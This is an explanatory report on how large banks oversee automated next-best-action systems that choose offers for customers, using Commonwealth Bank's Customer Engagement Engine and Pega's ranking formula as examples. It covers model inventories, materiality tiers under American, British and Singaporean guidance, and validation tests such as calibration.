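# Human oversight of automated customer decisions in large banks: review before deployment, sign-off and monitoring

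## How a large bank's system decides what each customer sees

Large retail banks use software to choose which offer, message, price or credit limit each customer gets. The software chooses again at almost every contact, such as when a customer opens the app, rings the call centre, visits a branch or uses a cash machine. Bank staff build the statistical models, write the rules and set the priorities behind these choices, but most of the choices are made without an employee present. Human oversight here means the arrangements that keep people answerable for the results. Banks register their models, test them independently, submit them to committees, control changes to them, monitor them in use and sometimes review individual cases.

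Software that selects one offer, message or service prompt for each customer contact is usually called a next-best-action system. Most of these selections are trivial, and an irrelevant banner for travel insurance does little harm. But the same software also determines whether a customer who has just lost a job sees a credit card offer or a message about deferring loan repayments.

### Commonwealth Bank's Customer Engagement Engine

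Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest retail bank, calls its next-best-action system the Customer Engagement Engine. McIntyre (2020), in *CommBank's analytics chief on how its AI-powered 'Customer Engagement Engine' is changing*, traced it to a single laptop in a branch at Penrith, in western Sydney, in about early 2016. Branch staff told the developers which conversations they thought worth having with customers. Once the staff liked the suggestions, the bank extended the tool to its other branches and then to its other channels. Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) gives 2015 as the start, probably because the wider programme began that year. The engine runs on Customer Decision Hub, a product from the American software company Pegasystems (Pega), and uses the bank's own store of customer data.

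By July 2023 the engine covered mobile apps, online banking, call centres, branches, text messages, email, chat and cash machines, according to Mi3's *53 million calls a day, “thousands” of live experiments, a billion dollars*, a trade-press account of a talk by Rachel Hansell, the bank's executive manager for personalisation. It handled alerts and service messages as well as marketing.

The published figures have grown over the years, though they do not all count the same thing. *CBA system suggests 20m customer conversations a day*, an early, undated iTnews report, gave a figure of 20 million suggestions a day. McIntyre gave 30 million decisions a day in September 2020, and Commonwealth Bank claimed over 35 million in June 2022. Two accounts from July 2023 disagree. Randazzo, Paik and Grushka-Cockayne, three business-school researchers, give 35 million decisions a day and 450 machine learning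 models, with each decision taking less than 300 milliseconds. Hansell gave 53 million and 1,000 models. She said the 53 million covered only the bank's inbound platform and that outbound messages would add a lot more. The researchers' count matches the bank's figure from a year earlier, so it may be an older number.

Newer figures are hard to attribute to the engine. Computer Weekly, writing some time after July 2024, reported about 55 million decisions a day and over 2,000 models, but for all of the bank's AI. Twimbit's *AI Spotlight* (2025), a consultancy report, attributes the 2,000 models to the engine alone in 2024. Computer Weekly also repeats a figure of 157 billion data points published in 2023 by Randazzo and colleagues, which suggests that some of these figures are repeated for years without being updated. Hansell's count is the most recent one that clearly refers to the engine,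 and like nearly all the others it comes from the bank.

### From log-in to message

When a customer opens the app, the engine starts with data on the products they hold, their recent payments and their responses to earlier messages. Some of the data come from outside the bank. McIntyre describes how, during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, a team at the bank used fire service feeds to identify the 124 postcodes most at risk. The bank then told customers there about emergency help when they logged in, called or visited a branch. People chose that data source and decided how the bank should respond to it.

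Next come the eligibility rules, which shorten the catalogue of possible actions. Pega's *Action arbitration*, a training page for the software, illustrates them with a fictional bank. A customer under 18 cannot get a credit card offer. A customer who seems likely to leave gets a retention offer instead of the card. A customer with heavy debts does not get an offer of a 30-year mortgage. Anyone can read these rules, but Pega also allows them to include predictive models, such as a model of how likely a customer is to default. A rule that bars risky customers from a loan offer is only as good as the model that identifies them. Reading all the rules can also take a lot of work. NAB (National Australia Bank), a competitor that uses the same Pega product, reports in an undated article that it has about 10,000 rules for some 550 actions.

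For each action that remains, a propensity model estimates how likely the customer is to respond. Data scientists build these models in Pega's software or in general tools such as Python. iTnews' *CBA calls its machine learning models after Avengers* describes analysts and decision scientists at Commonwealth Bank who build models that compete with one another. Many models are adaptive, which means they update themselves from customer responses while in use. People choose what counts as a response. Pega's ready-made model for web pages, for example, predicts whether the customer will click on a banner, and Pega treats the click as positive behaviour, although a click shows only that the message caught the customer's attention and not that the product suited them.

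Arbitration follows: the software ranks the permitted actions and takes the top one. Business managers set the priorities for this step.

The last stage differs by channel. In a branch, Randazzo and colleagues explain, the employee sees several suggested conversations, each with a note on why it is relevant, picks one using their own judgement and then records how the customer reacted. In the app, the same engine's winning message appears without an employee reviewing it first. Most traffic is on the phone app, and NAB puts the digital share of its own customer interactions at 98%.

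Commonwealth Bank has since given the software more to choose. In late 2023, its group chief information officer, Gavin Munroe, said that generative AI (models that produce text and other content) now determined the best screen to show each customer at log-in, according to iTnews' *CBA uplifts GenAI integrations*. The app had over 150 features by then, and the tiles in the middle of the screen changed with each customer's use. It is unclear from Munroe's remark how the generative AI was used. A language model might rank the tiles itself or supply one more input to the existing ranking, and the second arrangement would be much easier to inspect. The bank's 2025 report still describes the engine as a machine learning system, and its examples of generative AI are tools that answer questions from customers and business bankers.

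### The ranking formula

Pega's standard formula for arbitration multiplies four numbers:

priority = propensity × context × value × business weight

Propensity is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the customer will respond. Context is a multiplier for the customer's present situation, so that someone who contacts the bank to close an account gets a retention message first. Value is the financial worth the bank assigns to the action. The business weight, which Pega calls a business lever, is a number that staff set to move an action up or down the list. Adobe's *Create ranking formulas* describes similar inputs in a rival product. Banks can also switch to a different formula. Pega's documents describe the software as supplied, and Commonwealth Bank's settings may differ.

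Propensity multiplied by value is the average amount the bank can expect to earn, so a 2% chance of earning $300 is worth $6. The context multiplier and the business weight have no such meaning because they are numbers that express the bank's policy.

In this example, a credit card offer and a message about help for people in financial hardship have both passed the eligibility rules. The card offer has a propensity of 0.02 and a value of 300. The hardship message has a propensity of 0.10 and a value of 40. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is what the software uses.

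| Setting | Card offer | Hardship message | The customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and business weight at 1 for both | 0.02 × 300 = 6 | 0.10 × 40 = 4 | Card offer |
| Staff double the hardship message's business weight | 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 | Hardship message |
| Staff halve the card offer's business weight | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 4 | Hardship message |
| Staff add a context weighting of 55 for hardship | 6 | 4 × 1.55 = 6.2 | Hardship message |
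| Staff switch off the value factor | 0.02 | 0.10 | Hardship message |

With neutral settings, the app shows the card, although the customer is five times as likely to respond to the hardship message. Any multiplier above 1.5 on the hardship message makes the app show that message instead. The propensity models are the same in every row, so the change in what the customer sees comes from the settings.

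Staff can make each of these changes within the product. Pega's *Arbitration strategy* explains that the software divides a context weighting by 100 and adds 1, so 55 becomes a multiplier of 1.55. Pega's *Prioritizing actions based on customer relevance and business priority* (2022) says that users can turn each factor on or off. Pega's *Understanding Next-Best-Action Designer arbitration* says that a context weighting applies to all the actions in an issue or group, so one edit can change the priority of all of them.

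Reviewers should also question the value of 40. A card earns fees and interest, so the bank can estimate what an extra card is worth. A repayment deferral may earn nothing, at least at first, so whoever enters its value is deciding how much the bank wants customers to hear about it. Reviewers who check only the propensity models would miss this decision.

Banks can use business weights to promote sales as easily as customer welfare. In Pega's example, the mortgage business uses a weight to place its offer ahead of a credit card that would otherwise rank slightly higher. Commonwealth Bank has pursued both aims. Randazzo and colleagues report that its team tried sales messages in the pilot and then favoured service messages. Its chief analytics officer told McIntyre that within a year the engine was sending home-loan staff about ten times as many leads as before.

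The surest protection for the customer in the example is an eligibility rule that bars card offers to anyone in hardship, because it removes the card before arbitration. But the rule works only if the bank knows about the hardship, so for customers who have not told anyone, the ranking determines whether they see the offer.

### Approving a system and reviewing one decision

Banks commonly control risks like these through three lines of defence. The first line is the business that owns the risk, which here means the personalisation team that sets the weights and the product managers who want their offers seen. The second line is the risk function, which challenges the business. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two have done their work. In the example, the personalisation team would propose doubling the weight on the hardship message, and the risk function would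 ask which other messages customers would stop seeing as a result. Internal audit would later look for evidence that the risk function had asked this question.

The arrangement depends on the risk function understanding what it challenges. The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes risk functions as so cautious about AI that they may delay its use. Participants disagreed on whether that much caution was right. They attributed it partly to a shortage of AI expertise and partly to the wish to prove full compliance. Several doubted that risk staff could keep checking models by studying their inner workings, and suggested more testing and monitoring of what whole systems produce.

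All three lines work mainly on systems. According to Commonwealth Bank's 2025 report, a colleague independent of the developer reviews each model before launch. An authorised person then approves it, with a technical committee involved if the risk rating requires one. This approval covers in advance every decision the model will contribute to. Reviewing a single decision is different because a person looks at what happened to a particular customer and can change it.

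The bank does have staff review individual cases elsewhere. One of its models searches payment descriptions for abusive messages, which some people send with transfers of less than a dollar. It flags over 3,600 cases a year, or about ten a day, and a specialist team reviews them. Depending on severity, and with the customer's consent, the team can send the abuser a warning letter or restrict their digital banking. The Customer Engagement Engine makes 53 million decisions a day, an average of more than 600 a second. If employees spent ten seconds on each, reviewing one day's decisions would take more than 19,000 people, over half the bank's Australian workforce, a full working day.

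Oversight of personalisation therefore depends mostly on approval, which catches some faults better than others. A reviewer who looks at the whole system can find that it ranks card offers above hardship messages for nearly everyone who has recently lost an income. Reviewing individual cases would not reveal that pattern, because the formula worked as designed in each one. But approval cannot account for a customer who told a branch employee about a redundancy last week if nobody recorded it.

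Case review also needs a trigger, such as a complaint, and personalisation seldom produces one. Customers who are refused a loan know about it and can complain, but those who never saw the hardship message do not know that it existed.

### How common automated decisions are

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator, survey UK financial firms about AI roughly every two years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers responses from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. Of all respondents, 75% were already using AI. They reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI use cases. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the software could make a range of decisions alone but was designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous.

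The regulators' 2% is a share of use cases, not of decisions. An engine that makes tens of millions of choices a day may count as one use case, the same as a tool that sorts a few hundred invoices, so the share of customer decisions that software makes on its own could be far above 2%. It is also unclear how a bank would classify a next-best-action system, in which people set the weights and the software does the rest.

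In the 2024 survey, 84% of firms using AI had an accountable person for their AI framework, but most named three or more accountable people or bodies for their AI use cases. Only 34% said they fully understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it. Respondents attributed much of this gap in understanding to models bought from other companies.

The regulators published a fourth edition of their survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It found that 86% of 196 firms used AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed since 2024, and that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. Among those firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, software that carries out tasks in several steps on its own. Law firm Lewis Silkin's summary,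 *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), reports that most of the agents recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. Only 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. This figure is a share of firms and covers only agents, so it does not update the 2024 figure for use cases. Fewer than one in ten respondents used agents, or planned to use them, to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

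Lewis Silkin also reports that human approval and review before deployment were widespread, while ongoing monitoring and periodic review afterwards were much less common. 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems built in-house, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers, where most relied instead on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

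## Deciding which systems are reviewed, and how strictly

A large bank has too many systems to examine every one closely, so before testing begins, staff enter each system in the model inventory and give it a materiality tier, which sets the depth of the review. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later because nobody reviews a system that is missing from the inventory, and a system in too low a tier gets a short review that may miss its faults.

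### Registering a system

Staff first have to recognise that they have something to register. A marketing manager who switches on a predictive feature in a supplier's software update may not realise that it is a model. For this reason *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a review of banks by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, treats identification as a separate step before the inventory and the risk assessment. In November 2025 MAS published draft guidelines for the whole financial sector. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, MAS asked firms in the draft to use consistent criteria for identifying AI and to put a designated control function in charge of the search.

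The system's owner then fills in an inventory entry. The table below shows an entry with invented details for the card-offer model from the earlier ranking example. Its fields come from Mondaq's summary of the draft.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates how likely a customer is to respond to a credit card offer |
| Scope | Ranking offers in the app; not for approving cards or setting limits |
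| Model type | Adaptive model |
| Data used | Products held, recent payments, responses to earlier offers |
| Dependencies | Hardship flag, business weight on card offers, arbitration formula |
| Life cycle status | In use |
| Materiality tier | Low |
| Validation status | Short review before launch; next review in two years |
| Roles | Owner in card marketing, developer in data science, reviewer in model risk |
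| Documentation | Links to design notes and test results |

Reviewers should read the scope line with particular care. If the credit team starts using the model's score to decide who gets a higher limit, the model has a new purpose and probably belongs in a higher tier, even if its code is unchanged. The dependencies line shows what else can alter the result for the customer. Without it, the entry would describe a model that estimates responses quite accurately but omit the fact that a business weight can double or halve the effect of those estimates.

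The tier usually comes from a scoring sheet that the model's owner fills in. It asks how much money depends on the model, what the model is for and how complex it is. The model risk team in the second line checks the answers. The owner has a reason to score the model low, because a lower tier means an earlier launch and less paperwork. A top-tier model typically goes through full independent validation before launch and again at short intervals afterwards, while a bottom-tier model may need little more than a checklist.

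### The American guidance, old and new

The best-known official guidance on these steps comes from American bank supervisors. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known to bankers by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The same day, the OCC withdrew several related documents, which are listed in its *Model Risk Management* (2026) and include a handbook for examiners and 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

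The agencies attribute the change to their supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They also wanted a risk-based approach that each bank could fit to its size and models. According to law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the feedback suggested that people were applying the 2011 guidance more rigidly than the agencies had intended, especially at small local banks. The OCC had already told those banks in 2025 that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year. Orrick also sees the revision as part of a wider effort to concentrate supervision on material financial risk.

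Under SR 26-2, a model is a complex quantitative method or system that draws on theory from statistics, economics or finance to produce numerical estimates from input data. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation. It also excludes deterministic rule-based processes, which always produce the same output from the same input, unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them. The agencies also left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance's scope. According to Orrick, the complexity requirement is new, and the agencies dropped "mathematical" theories from the definition.

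The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, compared with an earlier figure of $1 billion, according to Orrick. Smaller banks may still need it if they have many complex models or unusual activities. The threshold makes little difference to the largest banks, which are far above it. SR 26-2 does not govern Commonwealth Bank's Customer Engagement Engine in Australia, because the bank's home supervisor is the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority. It would be relevant to a large American bank that ran the same software.

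Materiality under SR 26-2 depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can sometimes measure it in money, such as by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for. The agencies generally regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks as riskier than others. The bank considers materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which rises with complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data. SR 26-2 does not set a formula for combining the two or a number of tiers.

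The agencies let a bank simply identify the models it deems immaterial, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that could make them material. So although SR 26-2 describes validation before launch as the general practice, these models may receive almost none.

### What "no supervisory criticism" means

SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) has the same sentence with the word "alone" added after "guidance". The addition is consistent with a footnote in SR 26-2, in which the agencies keep the power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

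An examiner therefore cannot criticise a bank just because its inventory falls short of SR 26-2. But if a credit model is missing from the inventory, so nobody notices that it is broken and the bank makes reckless loans, the examiner can act on the lending. The examiner can also act if an offer model leads the bank to break a law against discrimination in lending.

SR 26-2 protects the bank's solvency better than it protects customers from poor personalisation. If a system shows card offers to people who would have been better off with a hardship message, the bank may stay profitable and may not have broken any law. An examiner relying on SR 26-2 would then have little to act on.

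The statement's legal effect is smaller than it may seem. Its footnote cites rules that the agencies had adopted by 2021, under which examiners do not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. SR 11-7 therefore had much the same legal standing in its last years, but according to Orrick it still led banks to invest heavily in documentation and regular validation. Banks may continue to do so, though Orrick is already advising them to reconsider their inventories and suggests that simple rule-based systems could be removed.

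### How a marketing model can end up in the lowest tier

SR 26-2 describes model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". SR 11-7 had referred to adverse consequences in general, including damage to the bank's reputation. The new wording does not specify whose finances count, but the surrounding text concerns risks to the bank. Harm to customers counts mainly when it costs the bank money through bad debts, compensation, fines or lost business.

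Some harm to customers never becomes a loss for the bank. Suppose a card-offer model offers a card to 25,000 customers who would be better off without it. One in ten accepts, and each of those 2,500 people pays $200 a year in avoidable interest. Together they lose $500,000 a year, which the bank records as income. The bank makes a loss on them only if enough of them default or claim compensation. A scoring sheet based on how much money the bank could lose would therefore give this model a low score for an outcome that customers would object to.

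A model that predicts responses to offers gets an even lower score because its purpose is neither to meet regulatory requirements nor to manage the bank's financial risk. It may rank below a model that a few treasury staff use once a month, even if it affects millions of people every day.

SR 26-2 does not require this result. A bank could reasonably count a large effect on sales as exposure, and the agencies expect more rigorous oversight where either exposure or purpose makes a model material. They also want banks to assess risk in aggregate, including how models interact and whether they share data or assumptions. This matters for a next-best-action system made of many small models. If 1,000 models each influence $2 million of revenue a year, and the bank's threshold for closer review is $10 million, all of them stay in the lowest tier. A bank that assesses them only one at a time will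 miss that together they influence up to $2 billion, or somewhat less where several models contribute to the same sale.

### Models and decision systems

A decision system determines what the customer sees. It combines propensity models with eligibility rules, business weights and an arbitration formula. SR 26-2's definition of a model fits the propensity models well but the other parts badly, even though staff can reverse the outcome without changing a model, as the ranking example showed.

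A rule that bars card offers to customers with a hardship flag is deterministic. It estimates nothing and needs no statistical theory, so it falls outside the definition of a model. The case is less clear when a rule contains a model, as Pega's software allows. If the bank bars offers to everyone whose estimated chance of default is above 8%, the model that makes the estimate belongs in the inventory. But the 8% cut-off is a policy choice, and a manager might raise it to 12% without the model reviewers knowing.

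A business weight is not a model by itself, but a bank could treat it as an assumption in a larger one. This depends largely on whether the bank classifies arbitration as a model. It could defend either choice, though treating arbitration as a model would take more work. Arbitration multiplies four numbers, which could count as the simple arithmetic that SR 26-2 excludes. However, propensity multiplied by value is an expected return, an idea from economics, and the definition of a model covers systems as well as methods.

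The agencies' section on suppliers may also support reviewing the weights in a next-best-action system. Where a bank customises a supplier's model to suit its business, sound practice includes documenting, justifying and evaluating the adjustments as part of validation. If a bank buys the system from Pega, the weights are arguably such adjustments. However, SR 26-2 does not mention marketing software, and a bank could argue that only the propensity models inside the product are models.

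Tools outside the definition still need suitable controls, which the agencies leave to each bank's wider risk management. One team may keep a register of models, another may maintain the rules and a third may set the weights, each with its own standard of review. Even if all three teams do their work properly, nobody may be responsible for checking how the combination affects a customer.

### Proportionate review and its limits

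The argument for lighter review of less important models is strong, mainly because expert reviewers are scarce. Suppose a full validation takes one reviewer six weeks and a light review takes half a week. A bank with 1,000 models, the number Commonwealth Bank's head of personalisation gave for its engine in 2023, would need 6,000 weeks to validate them all, or about 130 reviewers each working 46 weeks in a year. If the bank fully validates the 50 most important models and gives the other 950 a light review, it needs 775 weeks, or about 17 reviewers.

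Reviewing every model equally strictly would also harm some customers. A better model for finding people who need hardship support would be delayed in the same queue as a model for travel insurance banners. And 130 reviewers who spend most of their time on trivial models may well pay less attention to the serious ones than 17 reviewers who concentrate on them.

These savings depend on picking the right 50 models. If a bank ranks models by its own possible losses, it will review its capital models thoroughly but may give little time to those that steer people towards debt. Such mistakes are often hard to notice, because a light review produces little evidence for moving a model to a higher tier. Monitoring is a weak safeguard if it tracks only the response rate, since a card-offer model will have a good response rate if many people who are short of money accept its offers.

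A bank can keep proportionate review and still change what it measures. It has to consider how severe the result could be and how easily the customer can undo it, as well as how many customers are affected. Counting customers alone would push nearly every part of a next-best-action system into the top tier, including the travel insurance banner, even though a useless banner takes up a second of a customer's attention and a card debt can last for years. If staff score the possible harm to customers separately from the possible loss to the bank, and let the higher score set the tier, a model no longer gets a light review just because it is profitable.

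### The British and Singaporean approaches

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to UK banks of any size that have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. It covers all of those banks' models, including those used in marketing.

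SS1/23 defines a model much as SR 11-7 does, but more broadly in places. A model need not be complex, its inputs can be expert judgements and its outputs can be qualitative. The PRA also expects firms to consider applying the relevant parts of their model controls to deterministic methods, such as decision rules, that are complex and have a material bearing on business decisions. A large set of interacting eligibility rules is therefore much more likely to be reviewed under SS1/23 than under SR 26-2, although firms only have to consider applying the controls, and a single simple rule may still go unreviewed.

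Tiers under SS1/23 depend on materiality and complexity. The PRA lists the number of customers a model applies to as an example of size, which favours closer review of personalisation. But it also considers the firm's solvency and financial performance when judging a model's importance. Its definition of model risk includes breaches of law and damage to reputation, but these are also consequences for the firm. So a British bank could probably still justify putting its card-offer model in a low tier.

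MAS's guidelines give more weight to customers. Its November 2025 consultation paper, announced in *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), proposed assessing AI by impact, complexity and reliance. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, and MAS expects each institution to match its controls to its risks.

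According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, institutions are meant to set controls by considering how much autonomy the AI has and what would happen if it performed poorly. Basic policies are enough if poor performance is unlikely to materially harm the company, its customers or other stakeholders. AI for credit decisions, insurance underwriting and other activities with a high impact on customers needs stricter controls.

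Personalised offers don't fit neatly into either group. The Straits Times includes the design of marketing materials among the low-impact uses, but it would be a mistake for a bank to put its next-best-action system there too, because that system chooses which customers see a credit card offer and which see a message about hardship support. In the app, it also does this with a good deal of autonomy. MAS wants greater attention to AI that may lead to unfair access to financial products or unfair denial of them. A system that never shows a useful product to some groups of customers could raise this concern even if it refuses no one.

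The duties take effect in two stages. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, those covering oversight and risk management systems, including the inventory and the risk assessments, take effect on 7 October 2027. Those covering controls over the AI life cycle, and the skills and technology to run them, follow on 7 October 2028, though The Straits Times gives 8 October. In the year between the two dates, a bank can know which of its systems are high-risk without yet having to meet MAS's expectations for testing and monitoring them. The draft had proposed a single 12-month transition, according to Mondaq.

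MAS's guidelines are not law either, so a bank that departs from them commits no offence. But MAS can consider how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's overall risk. The American agencies have said they will not criticise a bank merely for not complying with their guidance, so a bank in Singapore has a stronger reason to keep a full inventory.

### Tiering three systems

An invented bank has five million app users. It uses a card-offer model to rank credit card offers and a credit-limit model to set limits on $8 billion of card lending. It also has a fixed hardship rule that blocks credit offers to 40,000 customers flagged for hardship. All three regulators leave the scoring to the bank, so the tiers below are only plausible readings.

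| System | SR 26-2 | SS1/23 | MAS guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card-offer model | Low: modest revenue, no regulatory or risk purpose | Low or middle: many customers, little effect on solvency | Middle, or higher if some groups miss out on useful products |
| Credit-limit model | High | High | High |
| Fixed hardship rule | None: outside the definition | Probably none: too simple to need model controls | Probably none by itself; covered if the bank registers the whole system |

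The credit-limit model is easy to classify as high-risk because it manages financial risk on a large portfolio and its errors hurt both the bank and its customers. The EU's AI Act also classifies the assessment of individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk.

How strictly a bank reviews the card-offer model depends on which risks it scores. If it scores only its own possible losses, it reviews the model with a checklist. If it also scores harm to customers, someone has to ask how the model treats people who are short of money but have not told the bank.

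The hardship rule is the lowest priority for review under all three approaches, yet it may do more to protect customers than either model. Suppose the hardship team moves to a new database and the flag stops reaching the next-best-action system. The rule still runs but finds no flags, so all 40,000 customers become eligible for credit offers. The card-offer model may rank the card high for many of them because people short of cash often respond to such offers. A check of the model would find nothing wrong, because the model would still predict responses as well as before.

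The bank can close this gap by registering the whole decision system as one entry, with linked entries for its models, rules, weights and formula. It then sets each part's tier by the worst result its failure could cause. A next-best-action system changes constantly, and full review of every edit would bring it to a halt. But a high tier need not mean a long review. The card-offer model may take weeks to validate because its behaviour is hard to predict. For the hardship rule, a tester can create a few dummy customers with and without the flag, check which offers appear, and repeat the test whenever the source of the flag changes.

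## Independent testing before launch

Once a system has been given a materiality tier, people who did not build it test it before customers see its results. Banks call this validation. For the card-offer model in the earlier examples, the validator receives the inventory entry, the developers' notes on their design choices, the data, the code and the results of the developers' own tests. The validator then writes a report that lists the model's faults, the severity of each, the fixes required before launch and the permitted uses of the model.

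### What makes a challenge effective

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other American bank agencies describe effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and get the model changed where necessary. These reviewers need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. A validator who has only reviewed capital models may not know what to ask about a model that updates itself every night. One who hopes to join the personalisation team may be reluctant to criticise its models. A capable, impartial junior analyst achieves little if the head of cards can launch the model over their objection.

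An auditor can check whether developers act on validators' findings by tracing those findings through the bank's records. If validators raised 200 findings in a year and the developers rejected or postponed 190 of them, the bank is paying for validation that provides little challenge to the developers.

Large banks often put validators in a separate unit within the second line, but the agencies do not require this. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the risk function is organised. This makes practical sense because the people who best understand a next-best-action system usually work close to it, and participants in the Bank of England's roundtables reported a shortage of AI expertise in risk functions. Even an independent unit will find few faults if it only checks that forms are complete.

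The argument for structural independence is about incentives. If the validator and the developer have the same manager, and that manager's bonus depends on launching by June, a finding that delays the launch is unwelcome to everyone. The review can suffer even if everyone is honest, because a validator who shares the team's assumptions tends to test what the team has already thought of. The agencies give misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as an example of a conflict of interest.

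The rigour of a review is also hard to judge from outside, whereas anyone can look up who decides a validator's pay. A separate reporting line is probably worth the cost for top-tier systems. For the rest, a skilled colleague from another development team may do a better job than a distant risk department. Commonwealth Bank's published practice is to have a colleague independent of the developer review each model, which allows either arrangement.

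### Purpose, data and design

Validators start with the model's stated purpose because it determines what every later test should measure. A purpose such as "estimates how likely a customer is to respond to a credit card offer" is ambiguous, since a response could be a tap on the banner, a completed application or an approved card. If the developers trained the model on taps and the card team reads its scores as the chance of a sale, the model will seem to fail even though it does what its developers intended.

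Validators next check the data. One common fault is including a field that the bank records only after the customer has responded. If the training data include "card application started", the model will appear to predict applications almost perfectly, then do much worse in use because the field is still empty when the model makes its prediction. Validators look for this fault by checking when each field was filled in.

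The bank's data is also limited by how the old system selected customers for earlier offers. If it showed the card mostly to customers with high salaries, the bank has little evidence about how other customers respond, so the new model's predictions for them are largely guesses. The usual remedy is to show the offer to a small random group of eligible customers for a few weeks and use their responses for training and testing.

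The agencies call the review of a model's design "conceptual soundness", and it covers the main modelling choices, the assumptions, the judgements behind them and the selection of data. Theory offers little guidance on why a machine learning model should give a particular customer a particular score, so SR 26-2 accepts more practical checks, such as measuring which inputs drive the scores or comparing the model with another. If a simple model with ten inputs performs nearly as well as a complicated one with 400, the developers should have to justify the extra 390 inputs. If the strongest input is the number of days a customer spent overdrawn last month, the validator should check which customers would receive the offers.

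### Held-out performance and calibration

A model can do well on the records it learned from by memorising them. Validators therefore test it on held-out records, which the developers did not use. Some of these should come from a later period than the training data, because the bank will apply the model to customers' future behaviour.

A common measure of performance is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen customer who responded than to a randomly chosen customer who did not. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

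The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration concerns their size. A model is well calibrated if, for every score *s*,

P(customer responds | score = *s*) = *s*

In other words, of all the customers with a score of 0.02, 2% respond. In practice, validators put customers with similar scores into bands and compare two numbers in each band:

calibration gap = average score in the band − (customers in the band who responded ÷ customers in the band)

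Arbitration makes calibration important. In the earlier ranking example, the card offer had a priority of 6 and lost to the hardship message, which had a priority of 8 after staff doubled its business weight. If the card model overstates every customer's propensity by half, the card's priority becomes 0.03 × 300 = 9, and the customer sees the card instead. The model's AUC stays the same, because multiplying every score by 1.5 leaves the customers in the same order. A validator who reported only the AUC would therefore miss the error.

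Low response rates make calibration hard to measure on small samples. If 1,000 customers each have a 2% chance of responding, the number who respond will usually fall between about 11 and 29 by chance alone. Validators also need to check calibration within separate groups of customers. A model that predicts 4% for everyone can look well calibrated overall even if 2% of older customers and 6% of younger ones respond.

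An adaptive model changes within days of launch, so its validator also has to test how it learns. One way is to feed it several months of past responses in their original order and check whether a short burst of unusual behaviour, such as Christmas spending, distorts its scores.

### How an accurate model can pick the wrong customers

A model can pass all these tests and still steer credit towards people who will struggle to repay it. Suppose 10,000 of a bank's 100,000 customers are short of money. Of these, 6% would accept a credit card offer, compared with 2% of the others. If the bank showed the offer to 10,000 customers at random, about 240 would accept. If it used an accurate model to choose the 10,000 customers most likely to accept, the model would pick those who are short of money, and about 600 would accept. The card team would make two and a half times as many sales, and the validator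 would still find the model well calibrated.

Bank transaction data can be used to predict which customers are financially vulnerable. Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos (2025), in *The double-edged sword of Big Data and AI for the disadvantaged*, used over 180 million bank transactions from about 100,000 people who had applied to a British lender for loans of £500 to £1,000. They built models to predict signs of financial vulnerability, such as a returned direct debit or a typical monthly balance below £100. The AUCs ranged from 0.756 to 0.911, and the machine learning models performed better than the simpler statistical ones. The researchers conclude that vulnerable people are easy to identify and target. They point out that a bank could use such predictions to offer early help, and that a predatory lender could use them to find customers.

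The lender served public sector workers in financial difficulty, so the models might perform differently on an ordinary bank's customers. The study also did not test a marketing system, but a propensity model learns from similar transactions. If customers in financial difficulty accept credit more often, the model will learn to favour them even if no one designed it to.

### Testing the objective, rules and ranking

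Validators can find this kind of fault only if they examine the whole decision system, starting with its objective. The developers could train the card-offer model to predict which customers will take the card and still be up to date with their payments a year later. The bank would then need at least a year of repayment records before training, and the model would learn more slowly, which is one reason teams prefer to predict clicks. Even this objective is imperfect, since a customer can keep up with card payments by cutting back on food.

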